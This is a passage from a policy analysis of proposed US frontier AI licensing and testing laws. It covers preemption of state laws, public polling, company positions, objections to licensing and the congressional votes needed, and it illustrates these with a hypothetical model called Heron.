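Anthropic's draft would also let the government stop a model before it does harm, but it would protect Larkfield better than the FRONTIER Act would. The department would have to convince a judge of a near-term danger, and evidence of the model's capability would probably not be enough without a likely attacker. The department might succeed if it could show that criminals routinely bypassed the safeguards of similar models within days.

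The Sanders–Casar bill would keep Heron off the market. If Heron counts as advanced AI, Larkfield could not lawfully have developed it during the pause. After the pause, Larkfield would need approval from the agency, which would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". The agency might approve a version of Heron without its hacking ability. If the agency classed the original as superintelligence, it would supervise Heron's destruction.

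Most of the texts therefore allow the release of a model that is dangerous but not about to cause harm. Whether the Senate drafts, the charter and the SAFE AI proposals would allow it depends on terms that nobody has published.

### What the states would give up

Developers want one set of federal rules instead of many state ones, so lawmakers who want stronger safeguards can offer preemption in exchange for them. The value of that trade depends on what the states already require. California's S.B. 53 generally gives large developers 15 days to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Illinois's S.B. 315 also requires an independent audit. None of the three laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

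The FRONTIER Act would match the stricter rule on most of these points. It would require incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours when lives are at immediate risk, and a yearly outside audit for large developers. It also adds licensed evaluators and stop orders, which the state laws lack. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue over violations of the disclosure and evaluation rules, though a federal lawsuit would block or pause theirs. The bill would give up relatively little of what existing state law requires, and the larger loss would be the states' freedom to adopt stricter rules.

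The June draft would limit preemption of state laws to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Accounts differ on how it would affect existing laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override Illinois's S.B. 315, but quoted Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, who said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

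The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that states could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

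The word "new" is ambiguous. If it means obligations that states create after the federal law, the three existing laws survive. If it means any obligation beyond what the federal law requires, a court might strike down the parts of those laws that go further. Developers and states could litigate the question for years.

The preemption clause protects developers of any AI model, but the federal duties apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations. A company with a smaller but dangerous model could therefore have no federal duties under the Act, and states could not impose new ones in those three areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan nonetheless describes preemption as matched to the functions that the Act takes over.

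The most important part of the July bill for licensing is its definition of outside auditing, which includes any requirement that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of developing or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore stop a state from creating its own frontier AI licence. It seems to leave more room for a state to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, since a ban is neither an audit nor a reporting rule. New York's legislature passed such a ban in 2025, but the final RAISE Act seems not to include it.

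Trahan's November revisions would turn the clause into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one survive and weaker ones are preempted. The published outline doesn't seem to specify how to decide which laws are more protective. If a state kept a 15-day deadline for incident reports but required a licence before release, a court could compare the duties one by one, striking out the deadline and keeping the licence, or it could judge the law as a whole.

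A floor would give developers much less of what they want. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Even if they are right, a clause limited to catastrophic risk would save much less, because the estimate covers state AI laws in general.

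*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel where Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said the real question was whether there was "a harmonized national approach or not". Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep state authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies to the June draft, and more strongly to the July bill, which would freeze new state rules in its three areas indefinitely. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, then let ordinary legal principles resolve direct conflicts.

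Butler's proposal would work well enough for rules that states have already tested, such as audits and reporting deadlines. It would help less with licensing, because no state has a frontier AI licence for Congress to copy.

Opponents of preemption can also wait. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and executive orders can't simply override those laws. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. That makes stricter state laws more likely and a federal ceiling on them more valuable to developers. If Congress adopts Trahan's floor instead, a state could become the first US jurisdiction to require a frontier AI licence.

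## Companies, opponents, voters and the vote count

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and polls show that large majorities want some kind of check on AI models before release. But a licensing law would need Republican votes in the Senate, and many more in both chambers if President Trump vetoed it. OpenAI, which suggested licensing in 2023, now supports compulsory testing by an agency that couldn't block a release.

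### Polls on approval and testing

When pollsters ask whether the government should regulate AI, a majority nearly always says yes. This is little evidence of support for licensing, because someone who wants regulation could be thinking of anything from a published safety plan to a ban. Fewer pollsters have asked what should happen before a company releases a model.

The survey question closest to licensing comes from *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Researchers gave 1,202 adults background information and arguments from both sides, then asked about tests run by the government or by a third party it had verified. An AI program that failed "would not be approved for general use". Support was 79 percent overall and 84 percent among Republicans. But the question concerned programs that make decisions about loans,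 jobs or medical cover, and the tests covered legal compliance, privacy, hacking and bias, so this support may not carry over to frontier models.

Other pollsters asked about advanced models or AI in general. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a poll by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, on whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger rules, had likely voters choose between pairs of policies for its *AI Toplines* (2026). Verasight, a polling company, paid for its own survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported a poll by the advocacy group ARI.

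| Poll | Dates and sample | Policy | Result | Closest tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | July 30 to August 7, 2025, 1,202 adults | No approval for decision-making AI that fails tests | 79% for, 20% against | Approval, but not aimed at frontier models |
| Demand Progress | October 2025, 2,000 adults | Companies must prove systems safe before release | 76% yes, 12% no | Approval, if an authority judges the proof |
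| The Hill, on ARI's poll | Published May 14, 2026, Republican voters | Mandatory independent testing | 71%, against 17% for voluntary testing | Audit |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Companies must submit advanced models for government review before release | 65%, against 22% for voluntary review | Compulsory testing |
| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | A formal government review process before wide release, compared with drug review | 68%, against 20% for light-touch oversight | Testing or approval |
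| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026, 1,690 adults | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% for, 11% against | Audit |
| Verasight | Same poll | Federal power to block a system found to pose a risk | 80% for | Stop order |

Most of these policies are weaker than a licence. A company that has to submit a model for review could still release it after a bad result, unless the law prohibited that. The power in Verasight's question applies only after someone has found a risk, so it is closer to a stop order. Licensing differs from the alternatives because it keeps a model off the market while officials are undecided. None of the questions covers that situation or mentions how long approval might take.

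Support seems to survive counterarguments. The Maryland researchers presented five arguments against testing before release. The most persuasive, which 69 percent of people found convincing, was that it would give federal officials too much power to build their own bias into AI. Most of those people must still have supported the proposal. But respondents had also read five arguments in favour, and at least 77 percent found each one convincing.

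Support for an AI restriction depends heavily on the alternative voters are offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban on building more powerful systems until research had proved them safe, which resembles the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but when the alternative was mandatory safety measures, only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the safety measures. A licensing bill might likewise be popular when it is the only proposal and less popular when compulsory audits are the alternative.

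Polls on AI regulation in general show that most respondents would accept slower progress. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults in late September, and 81 percent put safety ahead of innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In the same poll, 30 percent wanted a pause, 47 percent slower development, 14 percent the current pace and 5 percent a faster one, according to El Balad's Arabic report, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. A 2025 Gallup survey, summarised in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), found that 80 percent would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

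People are less sure who should be in charge. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 54 percent of registered voters gave a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry, compared with 51 percent for the federal government. In Verasight's survey, run a week after the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline, 56 percent said they didn't know enough to have an opinion on whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the model's safety.

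### What the midterm voters were voting on

In the NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House. The issue ranked last of the five NBC asked about, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Corruption in government scored 90 percent and the cost of living 89 percent. Only 23 percent called AI and data centres crucial. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't show how many voters wanted action on AI. Someone who disliked a noisy data centre nearby and someone who feared superintelligence would have given the same answer.

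Objections to the data centres themselves probably explain more of the result than distrust of AI does. Voters approved about 40 local measures against data centres, and none of them concerned the release of AI models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) does show that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also tended to oppose a data centre in their community. But Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports the reasons people gave in the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults. The environment was mentioned by 28 percent, quality of life by 15 percent and utility bills by 10 percent, while 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

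Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. That mandate could fairly include electricity prices and zoning, but not licensing, which few winning candidates had proposed. Voters also had no obvious party to reward for supporting licensing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), few people thought either party had an advantage on AI, although 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

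The election still matters for licensing, mainly because it changed who runs the committees. It also gave members of both parties a reason to fear looking too close to AI companies. That should make some AI law easier to pass, but a member who wants to look tough on the industry can vote for audits or a data-centre bill instead of licensing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic would accept

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on June 2, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary early access. It goes further than the order and proposes compulsory federal testing. Congress would first give CAISI a statutory basis, money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release.

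CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

Suppose CAISI tests Heron, the imaginary model, and concludes that it could help beginners attack hospitals. Larkfield, its developer, could publish this conclusion with a note of disagreement and release Heron the next day. If CAISI ran out of time, Larkfield could release Heron without any finding. The plan amounts to notification with a waiting period and no power to object, which makes it weaker than the 1938 drug law, under which officials could refuse a drug.

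In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) calls such an evaluator "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She points out that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension for late reviews instead of automatic permission. She also accepts OpenAI's aim of not putting one government censor between a company and the public as legitimate.

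The plan would still put some pressure on developers. A hospital that read CAISI's report might refuse to buy Heron, and a victim's lawyer could use the report to show that Larkfield knew of the danger. Federal agencies would also have to avoid models without a recognised evaluation. But these pressures work best on ordinary commercial risks and do little to prevent a catastrophe that Larkfield could never pay for, the kind of risk for which the argument for a veto is strongest.

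In return, OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress override state laws on the same risks once the federal system was in place. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that testing frontier models takes expertise, resources and access that no state can fully match. Khan worries that there could be a period with neither state rules nor working federal ones, because Congress can override state laws in one sentence but building a competent testing agency takes years.

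Anthropic was willing to give officials more power than OpenAI was. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, it published a framework modelled on aviation safety, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed tests. Khan calls this "a sharply different answer" from OpenAI's. Whether it amounts to licensing depends on whether a model can be deployed before its tests are finished. Anthropic's November draft bill is clearly a stop order rather than a licensing scheme. The Commerce Department had taken Fable 5 offline two days after the June framework appeared, which may have made Anthropic keener to limit officials' discretion, though the company hasn't given this as a reason.

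Both companies therefore accept compulsory outside testing but disagree about who should make the final decision. Their positions are partly self-interested, since each already employs large testing teams and would gain from a single national rule. Even so, the companies with most to lose haven't united against federal regulation the way chemical companies united against plant-security rules in 2002. But none of them is asking for a licence, unlike the space-launch companies in 1984.

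### The White House accord and Trump's objection to guardrails

Trump opposes new guardrails mainly because he thinks they would help China. He rejected calls for stronger safeguards on those grounds in mid-September, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). Chinese officials also disliked Amodei's call for a slower pace, calling it an American effort to contain China's AI industry.

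The administration's alternative was the September 29 accord, which carries no legal penalty for companies that break it. At a White House lunch, technology executives agreed to outside safety assessments, stricter internal controls and regular meetings on good practice.

The accord's terms for OpenAI are weaker than those the company offered in June to accept by law. Under the blueprint, a federal agency would test each leading model before release, while under the accord the companies choose their own assessors. This suggests that the White House, not the largest developers, was the main obstacle to compulsory testing in the autumn, though it doesn't show that the developers would have supported a veto.

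The accord could make a later law easier to pass in one way. If outside assessments become routine at the main companies, a law requiring them would change little for those companies, and they might even want it applied to competitors that hadn't signed. Licensing would still be a much larger step, because it would make the assessor's report a condition of release.

### Lobbying and campaign money

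Critics of strict AI rules began the election cycle with more money than supporters. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with commitments of over $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These early sums are not totals for the election.

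Donations don't reliably show where a donor stands on licensing. Much of the argument between the two camps has been about whether Congress should override state laws, and a donor can oppose preemption without wanting a federal licence. Lobbying records are also limited, because companies must report what they spend and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take or how much they spend on each bill.

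It is also hard to know what the campaign money achieved. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reported that voters rejected candidates backed by the industry. Those candidates might have lost by more without the help, and many lost in a year that was bad for Republicans generally. Money may be more useful after the election, when a company needs to persuade a few legislators to delay a bill rather than millions of voters. Nvidia, for example, has sought out Democratic lobbyists, though its immediate problem is chip exports.

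Supporters of licensing have public opinion and some respected researchers on their side, but no large company whose business would clearly benefit from it. This puts them at a disadvantage in a long negotiation over a bill's details, which most voters won't follow.

### The case against licensing

A licence can protect the companies that already have one. If an application cost $20 million and took four months, Larkfield, which earns about $2 billion a year, could afford it. A start-up with enough cash for one year would spend a third of that year waiting. Khan makes the same objection to OpenAI's milder plan, which she thinks could act as a tollbooth just as a start-up reached the frontier. In Verasight's poll, 43 percent thought the industry's own proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies.

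Supporters can reply that a high threshold would exempt nearly every start-up, and that the government could pay for the review. Training a frontier model already costs so much that the application fee would hardly matter. The delay is a more serious problem, because a start-up that plans to cross the threshold would still have to wait for approval. A short deadline would help if the agency had enough staff to meet it.

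Open models are harder to license because a developer can't withdraw published weights, which gives an official who must certify that release is safe a strong reason to refuse. Researchers and small companies that depend on open American models could end up using Chinese ones, since US licensing would not stop other countries from publishing theirs.

Supporters answer that officials should examine an open model before its release because nobody can undo the release. This is a good reason to treat open and closed models differently, but it doesn't solve the problem of foreign models. If the agency measured uplift against models anyone can already download, it would let many open models through while similar Chinese ones were available, and would stop only those well beyond them. This would reduce the harm to open development, though some would remain at the frontier.

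Another objection is that officials don't know how to measure what they would be licensing. Khan notes that there is no agreed test for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement. Officials can also take years to settle definitions. By June 2026 they still hadn't decided which cyber incidents companies must report under the 2022 law. Whoever writes the tests will also decide much of what a licensing law means, and the people best able to write them work for the developers.

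This objection is strong against a broad licence but weaker against a narrow one. Congress could begin with cyber risks, where tests are much better developed than those for loss of control, and reactor licensing also relied on expert judgement at first. Weak measurement is a problem for stop orders too, because the government would have to show that a model is dangerous. Under a licence, the developer would have to show that it is safe, which people who think a mistake could be catastrophic will prefer.

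People on both the left and the right worry about political abuse of licensing. A president who controls approvals could delay a critic's model and hurry through a friend's. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the June order already lets the NSA's director alone decide which models count as covered.

Supporters' best reply is that the alternative to a licensing law may be more phone calls and secret lists. A statute could require published standards, written reasons, deadlines and appeals, which would make favouritism easier to detect. The protection would be incomplete, because a president can usually dismiss the head of an executive agency, and a slow review can hurt a company as much as a refusal while leaving it no decision to appeal. Automatic approval after a deadline would limit abuse through delay, but would also let unexamined models through.

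Opponents' final argument is that the United States could lose its lead to China if American models have to wait for approval and Chinese models don't. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China. But in the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten gave high importance to human control of AI, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

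How much of the American lead a licence would use up depends on how long the review takes and what it covers. Suppose American developers are five months ahead of Chinese developers. A 30-day review before each release would cut their public lead to four months, but the delay wouldn't grow with each release, because they could train the next model during the review. A 180-day review would wipe out the lead. If developers also needed permission before training, each generation would start later and the delays would add up. Supporters of licensing can point out that restrictions on chip exports slow Chinese developers, and that a stolen American model would help China more than a month's delay would. But these arguments justify a fast review of releases more easily than a licence to train.

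### Four votes, or forty-two

Lau and colleagues gave the Democrats' margins on December 1 as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The House figures add up to 432, three short of the 435 seats. The table uses 259 and assumes every member votes and all Democrats vote yes. The 56 senators presumably include the independents who sit with the Democrats, such as Sanders.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
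|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats won all three missing House seats, they would need 28 House Republicans for an override instead of 31. Absences would also lower the number, because an override takes two-thirds of those voting. Each Democrat who voted no would raise it by one, and some probably would vote no, since the party disagrees about licensing itself.

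Some AI bills could plausibly win the votes of four Republican senators. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that deals with the cost of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Josh Hawley is the most obvious Republican to approach about licensing, because he supported a licensing framework in 2023 and has since sponsored a compulsory testing bill, but it is much harder to name three more.

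Overriding a veto would be far harder. Supporters would need about 18 percent of House Republicans and exactly a quarter of Republican senators to vote against their own president. The FRONTIER Act, a milder bill, has only 11 co-sponsors across both parties. Even if all 11 were Republicans who also supported licensing, an override would be 20 votes short in the House.

Changing the Senate's rules wouldn't help much. Democrats could use their majority to end the 60-vote requirement, but a licensing bill would still face a veto from Trump. Attaching the licensing requirement to a bill that he or his party badly wanted would be more promising. Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, on the annual defense bill. Members of both parties had reasons to pass that bill that were unrelated to the provisions he disliked.

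Trump might also sign a licensing bill as part of a bargain, as he did for stablecoins. An AI bargain would probably include federal preemption, quick deadlines and the support of several large developers. Many Democrats would reject preemption, so each concession that made his signature more likely could lose Democratic votes.

Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings for AI legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. This forecast covers AI laws in general. The chance of a licensing law must be lower, because most of the ways Congress could legislate on AI don't involve licensing. Anyone estimating that chance should specify whether the law must keep a model off the market until officials approve it, and whether a licence granted automatically after a missed deadline counts.

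The calendar also favors opponents. Unless Trump signs a licensing bill, lets one become law without his signature or has a veto overridden, no such law can be enacted before his term ends on January 20, 2029. The new Congress will have ended on January 3, so a bill would then have to pass the Congress that voters elect in November 2028.
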